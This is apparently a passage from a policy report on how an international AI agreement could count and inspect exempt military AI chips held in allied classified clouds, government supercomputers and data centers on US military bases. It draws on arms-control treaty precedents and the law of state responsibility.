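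Germany has two projects with Google. The first is for its armed forces, the Bundeswehr, whose state-owned IT company, BWI, will install two air-gapped systems by the end of 2027, according to heise online's *Bundeswehr relies on Google Cloud*. BWI had earlier sought to build a Bundeswehr cloud on Microsoft's technology, according to a Tenders Electronic Daily notice, *Etablierung einer Private Cloud Bundeswehr bei der BWI*. The second project would let three German intelligence services exchange secret files. *Deutsche Geheimdienste setzen offenbar auf Google* (Hesse, 2026) attributes this information to an October 2026 report by the broadcasters NDR and WDR, which put the cost at €500 million or more. A German blog post, *Vertrauen ist kein Update* (2026), adds that the start, planned for early 2027, has been delayed.

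| Cloud | Supplier | Where the hardware will be or is | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, Top Secret | Amazon | Three secret sites in Australia | Official, except the number of sites |
| Australia, military Secret | Google | Not public | Official |
| Britain, intelligence agencies | Amazon | Britain | Press |
| Britain, Ministry of Defence | Google | Not stated | Official |
| Germany, Bundeswehr | Google | Bundeswehr data centers | Company statements |
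| Germany, intelligence services | Google | Germany | Press |
| NATO training and analysis center | Google | Probably Poland | Company and NATO statements |

None of these sources gives the number of chips. The Australian Department of Defence (2025) said that all details of its Google contract would remain "strictly confidential". More allies may follow. Japan is reportedly preparing to move classified defense data to American providers from its 2027 fiscal year, according to the Lowy Institute's *What Japan can learn from Australia’s cloud sovereignty lead*.

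### Five parties to one server

Up to five parties may have a claim to a server or some responsibility for it: the state where it is located, its owner, its operator, the customer who uses it, and the country that exported its chips.

| Role | Australia's Top Secret Cloud | Bundeswehr cloud | NATO center's cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host state | Australia | Germany | Probably Poland |
| Owner | Probably Amazon's subsidiary | Probably BWI | Not public |
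| Operator | Amazon's subsidiary | BWI | Possibly Google |
| Customer | Australian agencies | Bundeswehr | NATO |
| Chip exporter | Probably the United States | Probably the United States | Probably the United States |

The German and Australian clouds both use American technology, but BWI buys and runs the German hardware itself, according to marineforum. A rule that assigns chips to the operator's country would therefore count the Bundeswehr's chips as German and the Australian agencies' chips as American.

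NATO's case is more unusual because the customer is not a state. NATO has no territory of its own, although Google Cloud (2025) said the data would stay "within NATO's sovereign territory". Breaking Defense reports that the center that will use the cloud is in Bydgoszcz, Poland. The Stack calls the cloud a managed service, which suggests that Google will help run it.

Less sensitive NATO work has no fixed host country. In September 2026 Amazon won approval to handle data marked NATO Restricted, the alliance's lowest classification. Users may run this work in any of Amazon's 15 regions in member states (Kelly, 2026, *AWS becomes first hyperscaler to secure 'NATO Restricted' approval*). A job could move from one country to another overnight without changing its customer or operator.

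"Exporter" is hard to define too, because a chip may cross several borders on its way to a data center. The most useful definition is probably the state whose export license the sale required, because that state has a record of the delivery.

### What Microsoft could see and switch off

An Israeli case shows how much an operator may know about a foreign military customer. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's electronic intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's commercial cloud, with much of the data in the Netherlands. Microsoft opened a review and found evidence for parts of the report, including the Israeli defense ministry's use of Dutch storage and of AI services. On September 25 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some storage and AI services for a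 unit of the ministry.

Microsoft said it had not read the customer's files. It had relied on its own business records, such as accounts and internal messages. These records showed which services the ministry used and where, but journalists had to tell Microsoft what the services were for. In May 2025, Microsoft had published a review that found no evidence that Israel was using its technology to harm people in Gaza, but the company acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers.

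The customer could also move faster than the operator. According to the Guardian, the unit moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August report, weeks before Microsoft disabled anything. A quarterly declaration based on workloads might have missed the transfer.

Amazon's staff in Australia will probably be able to see how busy Australia's classified servers are and shut them down, but they will need Australian clearances and will have to obey Australian secrecy law. In the Bundeswehr's data centers, its IT provider BWI will be able to do this, but Google won't. So a company's home state can rely on it for information about some allied clouds, but not all.

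### Claims of sovereignty

Andrew Shearer, Australia's intelligence chief, called the Top Secret Cloud "fully sovereign" at the 2024 press conference. A journalist asked whether the US CLOUD Act would apply. Under that 2018 law, American authorities can make American companies hand over data they control, even if they store it abroad. Rachel Noble, who ran the Signals Directorate, said the act would not apply because the centers would operate under Australian law.

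That answer is incomplete because the CLOUD Act applies to US companies' data wherever it is stored. Data Center Dynamics found it unclear whether the law covered the British agencies' data. The stronger argument for both countries is the practical one that Amazon's American parent cannot hand over files if it cannot access them. British agencies have reportedly said that Amazon will have no access, though it might learn something from their patterns of use.

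*UK Intelligence Agencies and the Commercial Cloud*, by Ardi Janjeva and James Sullivan of the British defense think tank RUSI, accepts that storing the data in Britain reduces the risk. It adds that no British company could have done the job, and that a supplier's interests may diverge from the agencies' over time. *Rewiring the state* (2026), by Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, is harsher about public-sector computing in general, calling dependence on overseas providers a weakness that adversaries can exploit. Stan (2026) writes in *Britain's US cloud habit is now a billion-pound risk* that the government cannot fully see inside the systems it relies on.

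The German dispute is mostly about whether the US government could switch the cloud off. In heise online's *Dependencies in the Bundeswehr*, the conservative legislator Roderich Kiesewetter compares the cloud to the F-35 fighter, which depends on the United States for maintenance and updates. The Green politician Konstantin von Notz points to the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, who reportedly lost his Microsoft email account after US sanctions, though Microsoft has said it never stopped serving the court itself. Google and BWI reply that the Bundeswehr's system has no direct connection to Google and that BWI checks every update before installing it. In osna.fm's *German Military's Google Deal Faces Political Backlash*, Marie-Agnes Strack-Zimmermann, who chairs the European Parliament's defense committee, argues that data in BWI's centers is outside US jurisdiction.

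The air gap addresses the fear of a sudden shutdown, but a slower form of dependence remains. In a letter to German officials, *Informationen zu VergabeBeschG, Cybersicherheit, Sovereign Cloud, AI-Mode*, Google wrote that the system can in principle run without updates. But nobody would fix newly discovered security flaws, and the Bundeswehr would eventually need new chips. *Vertrauen ist kein Update* makes the same point about the German intelligence services' cloud, which Chancellor Friedrich Merz has called sovereign enough.

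These claims matter for an AI agreement because a government that says it fully controls its cloud can hardly refuse to declare the chips because Amazon owns them. But the same governments want to share the computing. Brookes reports in *Spooks’ Top Secret cloud to share ‘vast amounts of data’* that Marles wanted a "common computing operating environment" with American forces, and that Shearer said Australia had designed the cloud from the start to work with American and British systems. American and Australian analysts may therefore use chips in each other's countries.

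### Who should declare the chips

The capacity of Australia's cloud is secret, but suppose it is 2,000 H100-equivalents. Data Center Dynamics converts the A$2 billion to US$1.3 billion, and the spending formula used earlier for American orders then gives a range of about 75 to 3,700 H100-equivalents. Two thousand H100s could finish a 10^25 FLOP training run in just under five months.

Suppose also that a British agency with 1,000 chips at home needs 500 more for three weeks during a crisis, and borrows them in an American classified region. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but the shared systems would make it easier. The last column of the table covers what would happen to the 2,000 chips if Australia had not joined the agreement.

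| Who declares | Australia's cloud | British work on American chips | Australia outside the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host state | Australia, all 2,000 | United States, 500 | Nobody |
| Customer state | Australia, but only the chips it rents | Britain, 500 for three weeks | Nobody, unless a member rents some |
| Operator's home state | United States, all 2,000 | United States, 500 | United States, all 2,000 |
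| Host and customer together | Australia, in both roles | United States and Britain | Nobody |
| Host and operator's home state together | Australia and the United States | United States, in both roles | United States alone |

The simplest option is a host-state rule, which makes the country where the chips are located responsible for them. Chips stay in one place for months, inspectors can find them, and the host country controls access to the site. But a chip's location is a poor guide to who benefits from it, so Britain could do much of its military computing in America and declare almost nothing.

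Under a customer rule, the customer who benefits from the chips declares them, so chips that nobody has rented are left out. If Australian agencies used 1,400 of the 2,000 chips, the other 600 would not be counted in anyone's total. Short loans are also hard to record. The British loan comes to about 115 chips when averaged over a 91-day quarter, but it might be zero if counted on the quarter's last day.

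Counting chips against the operator's home state covers clouds in allied countries that stay out of the agreement, but it causes friction with allies that join. If the United States had a cap of 10,000 exempt chips, Australia's cloud would use up a fifth of it. The US government would then have a reason to tell Amazon to keep the cloud small, which would undermine Australia's claim to sovereignty. The United States might also have to ask Australia how many chips the cloud has, because Amazon's subsidiary could not lawfully reveal the number. Companies could also avoid the rule by changing the operator. In 2021, the French firms Capgemini and Orange planned such an arrangement, in which they would run Microsoft's software in data centers they controlled.

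A joint declaration makes disagreements visible, since two governments must sign the same number. Each government also learns more about the other's military computing, which close allies may not mind. Which two governments should sign depends on the case. Having the host and the customer sign works for the British loan but adds nothing in Australia, where the same state is both.

The worst errors come from mixing the rules. If each government chooses its own, Australia's 2,000 chips can appear in two national totals or in none:

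| | United States counts chips on its territory | United States counts chips its companies operate |
|---|---|---|
| Australia counts chips on its territory | Once, by Australia | Twice |
| Australia counts chips its companies operate | Not at all | Once, by the United States |

Each government in the bottom left cell has followed its own rule honestly. If four allied clouds of this size were all missed in the same way, they would together hold 8,000 H100-equivalents, about enough to finish a 10^26 FLOP run in a year. Separate air gaps would make it hard to use them for one run, but a cap that left them out would still miss an amount of computing almost as large as the cap itself.

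### What the law of state responsibility offers

The UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility hold a state responsible for the acts of its own agencies, of companies that its law empowers to exercise governmental authority, and of people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice required "effective control" of the particular operations. It held that American money and training for the Contra rebels did not make the United States responsible for everything they did.

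Under these rules, if an Australian agency ordered a forbidden training run, Australia would be responsible for it even if Amazon's staff started it. The United States would not be responsible merely because Amazon is American. The host state also has some duties, because the same court held in the *Corfu Channel* case (1949) that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights.

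The rules work badly for an ally that has not joined the agreement. Article 16 makes a state responsible for knowingly helping another state commit a wrongful act. But training a large model would not be wrongful for Australia if Australia had never promised not to do it, so the United States could let Amazon help without breaching Article 16. The agreement would need its own ban on helping non-members with such training.

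More fundamentally, the law of state responsibility is poorly suited to a cap. It assigns blame after a breach, and several states can share the blame for one act. Under a cap, a chip shared between several states would be counted more than once. It is also much harder to prove who controlled a particular job than where a server is, especially if the server is air-gapped.

### Tanks in Germany, missiles in Britain

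Arms control has dealt with military hardware on foreign soil before. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) limited tanks, artillery and aircraft between the Atlantic and the Urals, and it counted an American tank in Germany as American. When inspectors visited a site in Germany that held only American equipment, the United States took on the rights and duties of the inspected party.

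Only the United States and the Soviet Union were parties to the 1987 INF Treaty, but the United States kept its missiles in Britain, West Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands. Soviet inspections there needed the hosts' consent, which the five countries gave in a separate agreement with Washington. An AI agreement between the United States and China would need similar consent from every ally that hosts a US-run cloud.

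West Germany also owned 72 Pershing 1a missiles, whose nuclear warheads the United States controlled. The Soviet Union wanted the missiles eliminated, but the United States refused to negotiate over an ally's weapons. Chancellor Helmut Kohl resolved the dispute by promising to dismantle the missiles if the two superpowers carried out their treaty, so the treaty text left them out. An ally unwilling to join an AI agreement might make a similar promise about its own cloud.

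A 1999 revision of the CFE Treaty came closest to solving the counting problem. It gave each country one ceiling for the equipment it owned and another for all equipment on its territory, including other countries'. Each tank deliberately counted toward both its owner's ceiling and that of the country where it was located, and the two totals were kept separate. The revision never entered into force, partly because of a dispute over Russian troops in Georgia and Moldova.

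The comparison with tanks is limited because one army normally owns a tank, drives it and decides where it goes. A server can be used by Australia and then by an American agency on the same day without moving, and neither ledger would show the change.

### A two-ledger rule for chips

The 1999 design could still work for exempt chips if the second ledger recorded customers in place of owners:

1. The host state declares every exempt chip on its territory, whether or not anyone is using it.
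2. Each entry names the customer state, and the chip counts toward that state's cap. Spare chips count toward the host's.
3. The operator's home state checks the number against the company's delivery records.
4. If the host has not joined, the operator's home state declares the chips and counts them toward its own cap.

Australia would declare and answer for its 2,000 chips. The British loan would appear in the American territorial ledger throughout. If the parties required a record of each transfer above some size, the loan would move to Britain's cap for three weeks. NATO's chips would count toward Poland's cap unless the members agreed to divide them.

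The United States would dislike the fourth rule, because it would lose a fifth of its cap if Australia refused to join. But without the rule, any company could put a large exempt cluster in a friendly country outside the agreement. The rule would also apply to an Alibaba data center that served a foreign army. It doesn't work when the operator is local, as with the Bundeswehr's cloud. In that case, the state that licensed the chips' export would have to declare them, and it would know how many it had approved but not how many still worked.

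Giving each country its own cap would favor the side with more allies. If every country could exempt 10,000 chips, the United States, Britain, Australia and Germany could exempt 40,000 between them and share the computing, while China, which has few comparable allies, could exempt only 10,000. The original CFE Treaty avoided this problem by limiting each bloc to 20,000 tanks and letting its members divide them. But the Warsaw Pact dissolved the year after the treaty was signed, and the bloc limits soon made little sense. A shared cap for close allies would suit the clouds they are now building, but the agreement would have to specify what happens to a country's share if it leaves the alliance.

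## Choosing between government supercomputers and commercial clouds for exempt work

Allied clouds need complicated counting rules mainly because an American company may own or run chips that another state uses. If every government owned and ran its own exempt computers, each computer's host, owner and customer would be the same state. The United States already works this way for nuclear weapons research, and it publishes more about those machines than about any classified cloud region.

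### The nuclear laboratories' machines

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California simulates nuclear weapons on a supercomputer called El Capitan. It came second in the November 2026 TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). El Capitan has about 44,500 AMD MI300A chips, each roughly as fast as an H100 at AI work, so it has about 44,000 H100-equivalents.

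A benchmark result supports that estimate. Открытые системы's *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026) reports that El Capitan did 16.7 × 10^18 operations per second in a test that, like AI, uses some low-precision numbers. About 42,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed would match that. TOP500's (2026) efficiency figure implies that the machine drew about 30 megawatts in the main ranking test. If Livermore stopped all other work on the machine, El Capitan could finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in a little over two months.

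A supercomputer's rank is a poor guide to its AI capacity, because the main test uses high-precision arithmetic that AI rarely needs. China's LineShine, which has led the ranking since June 2026, has no AI accelerators, according to *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026). An agreement that counted only AI chips would leave LineShine out.

Venado, at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, is much smaller, but it runs a frontier company's model. It has 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper superchips, each with a GPU of the H100's generation, so it holds roughly 2,560 H100-equivalents. In January 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to put one of OpenAI's reasoning models on it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025). Seven months later Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that OpenAI's o3 was running there for researchers from Los Alamos,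 Livermore and Sandia, the three nuclear weapons laboratories. By then OpenAI had released a newer model, GPT-5.

Venado spent its first year on unclassified science and moved to a classified network in 2025. Under an exemption based on accreditation, all 2,560 chips would have gone from monitored to exempt, although they stayed where they were. A ledger of purchases and shipments would not record that change, so the agreement should treat a change of network like a delivery of chips.

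### Machines under construction

Los Alamos is preparing two larger systems, Mission and Vision, which HPE will build with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. Los Alamos National Laboratory says Mission will do only classified work and will replace an older weapons computer, Crossroads, in 2027. In July 2026, NNSA (2026) expected the first processor server to arrive for testing that summer and the two systems to be fully deployed in 2027 and 2028. NVIDIA says Mission will combine GPU nodes with 2,300 separate ordinary processors. A count of AI chips would leave those processors out.

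HPE (2025) describes both machines as part of a $370 million Energy Department investment. Amazon plans to spend up to $50 billion on its government regions, about 135 times as much.

Most of the other new government machines are for open science. Nvidia had won seven Energy Department supercomputer contracts by late 2025 and AMD two, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia unveils Vera Rubin supercomputers for Los Alamos National Laboratory*. Two systems at Argonne National Laboratory, Solstice and Equinox, will use Oracle and Nvidia hardware, according to ITPro's *A Chinese supercomputer just secured first place on the Top500 list*. In October 2025, Nvidia announced plans to install 100,000 Blackwell chips in Solstice, or about 250,000 H100-equivalents. Argonne does mainly civilian research, so most of Solstice's work would probably stay monitored, and an exemption for "government supercomputers"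 would wrongly include that work.

### How they compare with commercial clusters

The table compares the classified machines with commercial sites. It uses Epoch AI's estimate for Google and the earlier assumption of 1.4 kilowatts per H100-equivalent for the last two rows.

| Site | H100-equivalents | Power | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venado | 2,560 | About 2 MW, at El Capitan's rate per chip | US government |
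| El Capitan | 44,000 | About 30 MW in a test | US government |
| Google's Omaha site, September 2026 | 199,000 | 237 MW, without cooling | Google |
| A 100-megawatt data center | 71,000 | 100 MW | Any |
| Amazon's whole planned government expansion | 930,000 | 1,300 MW | Amazon |

El Capitan has less than a quarter of the AI capacity of one Google site, and the gap is probably widening. 翁 reports that the combined speed of all 500 machines in the ranking rose by only 4.4 percent in the six months to November 2026, and that only 27 of them were new, the fewest since the list began. The organizers say new hardware is going into AI data centers instead.

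Classified users may need far less capacity than Google has, however. The 100,000 analysts with AI agents in the earlier example needed about 12,000 H100s, just over a quarter of El Capitan's capacity. Government machines are small compared with the clusters that train frontier models, but one or two more of El Capitan's size could run already trained models for a lot of people.

### The Pentagon's own data centers

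The Pentagon also has its own computing. DISA runs ten data centers in the United States and overseas, and an on-premises cloud called Stratus. Perez reported that more than 1,500 people work on DISA's cloud and data-center operations. DISA is extending Stratus to sites abroad for the commands responsible for Europe, the Middle East and the Indo-Pacific.

It is unclear how many AI chips these sites hold. DISA treats Stratus and the commercial clouds as parts of one "hybrid" service, and a broker's office helps each unit choose between them. An agency could therefore move a job from a company's chips to the government's without buying anything. A declaration that covered only one set of chips would not show the move.

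### Commercial hardware in a government building

Companies are involved even when the government owns the computers. HPE builds the Los Alamos machines with Nvidia's chips, and a private company, Triad National Security, manages the laboratory for the Energy Department. Google will install its air-gapped cloud at a customer's site, as it is doing for the German armed forces.

Who owns the servers in such a building affects the count. If the government buys them, the supplier records a sale and the chips have a clear new owner. If the company rents them to the government, they remain in its general inventory, and it could later move them to a commercial hall. The government can admit inspectors in either case, but under a rental contract the inspectors would also need the company's records of what it delivered and removed.

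### Private data centers on military land

Since 2025 the armed forces have been offering land on their bases to private developers. An executive order of July 2025 directed the Defense, Interior and Energy departments to lease federal sites for projects of 100 megawatts or more, according to CoStar's *Pentagon's real estate mission*. A single 100-megawatt project could hold more AI computing capacity than El Capitan.

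| Site | Announced status |
|---|---|
| Five Air Force bases, in Tennessee, California, New Jersey, Arizona and Georgia | The Air Force asked for proposals in October 2025 |
| Fort Bliss, Texas (1,384 acres) | The Army chose the investment firm Carlyle in March 2026 and expected operations to begin in fiscal 2027 |
| Dugway Proving Ground, Utah (1,201 acres) | The Army chose the data-center company CyrusOne in March 2026 and expected operations to begin in fiscal 2029 |
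| Three Air Force and Space Force bases in Alaska | The Air Force sought interest in February 2026 and took further steps in April |
| Nine Army bases in nine states | Bids are due on January 18, 2027 |

The Department of the Army's (2026) January terms require the tenant to design, finance, own and operate the data center, then dismantle it and restore the land. Bloomberg Government's *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases* (2026) reports that the first leases will run for 50 years. But the choice of Carlyle and CyrusOne only opened exclusive negotiations (U.S. Army, *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers*, 2026), and it is uncertain whether either company had signed a lease by late 2026. The Army included Fort Hood and Fort Bragg in both its January and November offers, so the first round probably produced no deal for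 them.

The Army calls the data centers commercial but expects them to increase the computing power available to soldiers. Citing the Financial Times, 李's *以土地换算力* puts each of the first two projects at about $2 billion and describes the Army providing land in exchange for computing. It adds that, in the longer term, the Army wants campuses that combine commercial computing, sensitive military data and their own power supply.

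Such a campus would be very hard to classify by location. If the agreement exempted everything inside a military base, Carlyle's commercial customers at Fort Bliss would be exempt too. If the exemption instead required an accredited network and a government customer, only the Army's share would be exempt, but inspectors would have to enter the base to check the rest.

The November offer ties the bases and data centers even more closely. The Army will reject proposals for a data center without a power plant, according to Cook (2026), *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*. The developer must also be able to supply the base with power for 14 days if the public grid fails (Udinmwen (2026), *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers*). Inspectors who metered the power plant would then measure the base's electricity use together with that of the chips. An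 order to shut down the site for a violation might also cut off the base's emergency power, unless the order applied only to the computers.

The government is pursuing similar projects on other federal land. DCD's October 2026 article *US considering 35 data center-related developments on public land, land records say* classes 17 of the 35 as campuses. The NNSA has selected the contractor Amentum for an AI data center and energy project at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, where the agency processes tritium for nuclear weapons.

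### The proposal against shared sites

In November 2024, before any of these offers, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart argued the opposite in their survey of verification methods, recommending that AI data centers not be part of sensitive military facilities. Inspectors have to visit a data center to count its chips, and on a military base they might also learn things unrelated to AI. The host would therefore have good reason to restrict the visits, and other governments could not easily tell whether it was being cautious or hiding a violation.

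They also argue for keeping AI chips apart from other large computers, because a power meter for a whole building can reveal little about AI if something else in the building also uses a lot of electricity. El Capitan is a difficult case by that standard, since the same chips can run weapons simulations one week and train a model the next.

Scher and Thiergart want developers to keep the weights of powerful models in a few very secure data centers. The guards and fences at a military base would help protect weights from theft, but a government can also post guards at a civilian site that isn't next to a missile range.

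The proposal is strongest for monitored computing, because inspectors would visit those chips often. It is less clear what the proposal means for exempt computing, which is sensitive wherever it is. The same reasoning probably supports keeping commercial chips off military bases and exempt chips away from commercial campuses.

Scher and Thiergart rated this separation as highly feasible within one or two years. Their rating was reasonable when few such projects existed, but separation will become much harder once developers have spent billions of dollars on bases.

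### Comparing four kinds of site

A state could put its military AI work in a government-owned site, a commercial building used only for classified work, a campus with both commercial and classified halls, or an ordinary commercial cloud. The table applies to a government that cooperates with inspectors but wants to protect its secrets.

| | Government-owned site | Dedicated commercial building | Shared campus | Ordinary commercial cloud |
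|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | Easiest, because the chips have one owner and one purpose | Fairly easy if inspectors watch the entrance | Hard, because chips can move between halls | Easy in total, hard for the military's share |
| Inspection | One owner must agree, but weapons sites add legal barriers | Government and company must agree | Both must agree, and commercial neighbors may object | Easiest, because no classified data is present |
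| Secrecy | Strongest | Strong | Strong inside the hall, weaker for power use and deliveries | Unsuitable for classified data |
| Cost | Probably lowest for steady work | Higher, because the company needs a profit | Lower than a separate building | Lowest for occasional work |
| Speed of renewal | Slowest | Fast, after security approval | Fast, after security approval | Fastest |
| Dependence on suppliers | Mainly on makers of chips and models | Also on the operator | Also on the operator and the shared power supply | Almost complete |

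Existing government machines are the easiest exempt computers to count but among the hardest to inspect. El Capitan's location, chips and speed, for example, are public. But the weapons laboratories use these machines for nuclear weapons work, and if a visit revealed weapons data, the Atomic Energy Act would apply. A government that wants a site it can open to inspectors should therefore avoid these laboratories. One of DISA's data centers might be a better choice.

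A large government site also has many places to hide chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* lists three kinds: among the declared servers, in rooms that supposedly contain no chips, and in secret rooms. Inspectors can check all three in a single-purpose building in a day or two, but a laboratory or an army base may have hundreds of buildings. The paper also suggests making each site keep chips for a minimum period before shipping them out, so that the host can't always claim that missing chips have just been shipped.

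Cost depends mainly on how steadily an agency uses its chips. Suppose an H100 costs $40,000, including its share of the server and network. Renting one continuously for four years at $2 an hour would cost about $70,000, so an agency with steady work would probably save money by buying, even after paying for electricity and staff.

If the agency needs 11,000 extra chips for three weeks a year, buying them would cost $440 million, while renting them at $2 an hour each would cost $11 million a year. This usual advantage of the cloud is much weaker for secret work, because classified data needs dedicated hardware and the provider can't rent the spare chips to commercial customers for the other 49 weeks. If the provider replaced the chips every four years, it would have to charge about $20 an hour per chip just to recover their price. The idle chips would also be the easiest ones for a company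 to use for a hidden training run.

### The case for a few declared government sites

If the United States moved all its exempt AI work to six government sites and declared them, any chip in a commercial data center would be monitored, whoever used it. Companies would record chips for classified work as ordinary sales to the government, and could no longer explain missing chips by saying they were in a classified hall. Developers would also find it harder to disguise commercial training as exempt work, because they would have to bring their staff and data to a government computer.

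The inspections could be few and simple. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) points to a treaty that allowed a limited number of highly structured inspections to count specific hardware, and suggests a similar approach for data centers. This would work much better for six buildings than for an unknown number of halls on commercial campuses. The inspectors also wouldn't need a warrant against a company.

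Military planners would object that declaring six sites would give an enemy six targets. JWCC requires each cloud company to spread out its data centers, presumably so that one disaster can't stop the service. The parties could exchange the locations in confidence, but an enemy government would still receive them. The United States can tolerate publicity for El Capitan, an important classified computer. But losing El Capitan would delay weapons research, while losing the computers that support an operation could lead to deaths within hours. Those systems need backup sites, and the agreement should allow enough of them.

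The move would also reverse more than a decade of purchasing, just as Amazon is offering intelligence agencies credits to move more work to its cloud. Judging by Mission and Vision, new government machines would take two or three years to arrive. A sensible transition would start with new AI chips and leave databases and other ordinary computing where they are.

### The military's case for commercial clouds

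The best argument for commercial clouds is that they get new technology sooner. HPE announced the Mission and Vision supercomputers in October 2025, and they won't be fully deployed until 2027 and 2028. AI companies release new models every few months, and a military that waits years for hardware could fall behind an opponent that gets it sooner. insideHPC's *AWS to Invest up to $50B in AI Supercomputing* quotes Amazon's cloud chief, Matt Garman, saying that the company's expansion "removes the technology barriers that have held government back". Garman was promoting Amazon's own product, but the schedule for Mission and Vision shows that government supercomputers can take years to deploy.

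Part of the delay, though, comes from the government's own procedures, which also affect commercial suppliers. Microsoft's GPT-4 service had to wait for accreditation even though its hardware was already running. The government could buy servers in smaller batches every year instead of ordering one large machine every five years. That would suit inference, because each copy of a model needs only a few servers.

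Commercial clouds also have room to grow. If the 1.3 million users of GenAI.mil worked with AI agents as heavily as the analysts in the earlier example, they would need about 156,000 H100s, the equivalent of three to four El Capitans. The government would struggle to build that much capacity quickly. But GenAI.mil is unclassified, so it could stay on monitored commercial computers without exposing secrets. Capacity is therefore a much stronger reason to use commercial clouds for military computing in general than for the part that needs an exemption.

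Government supercomputers also need staff, but Amazon and Microsoft employ many of the people who know how to run large AI clusters, and the government can rarely match their salaries. Contractors can provide some of these staff, as Triad does at Los Alamos, although the government would then depend on a contractor instead of a cloud company. If the government owns the building, it can at least change contractors without moving the chips.

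Depending on a cloud company is not always a disadvantage for the military. With four competing providers, the military can move work if one raises its prices or refuses a task. A government data center full of Nvidia chips would still need Nvidia's software and spare parts, as well as models from a handful of developers.

The best compromise is probably to divide exempt work by activity. Training on secret data could go to a few government-owned sites, because it needs many chips in one place and is what an agreement most needs to limit. Inference could stay in dedicated commercial buildings, which the companies can renew faster and spread across the country. Each building should have its own entrance and electricity meter, and no commercial hall next door. Unclassified military work could run on ordinary monitored clouds. Some secret training might still take place in the inference buildings,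 but inspectors would know that any sign of large-scale training there was suspicious.

Shared campuses are the worst choice for new exempt capacity. The Army can still avoid building more of them because it has not yet received all the bids for its nine new sites. Perkins Coie's *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (2026) notes that the government may keep inspection rights over data centers on its land. The Army could use each lease to extend those rights to inspectors under a future agreement and to require a separate gate and meter for the commercial halls. Adding these terms later would require the tenant's consent, and Cook reports that the leases will last 25 years, with a possible extension.
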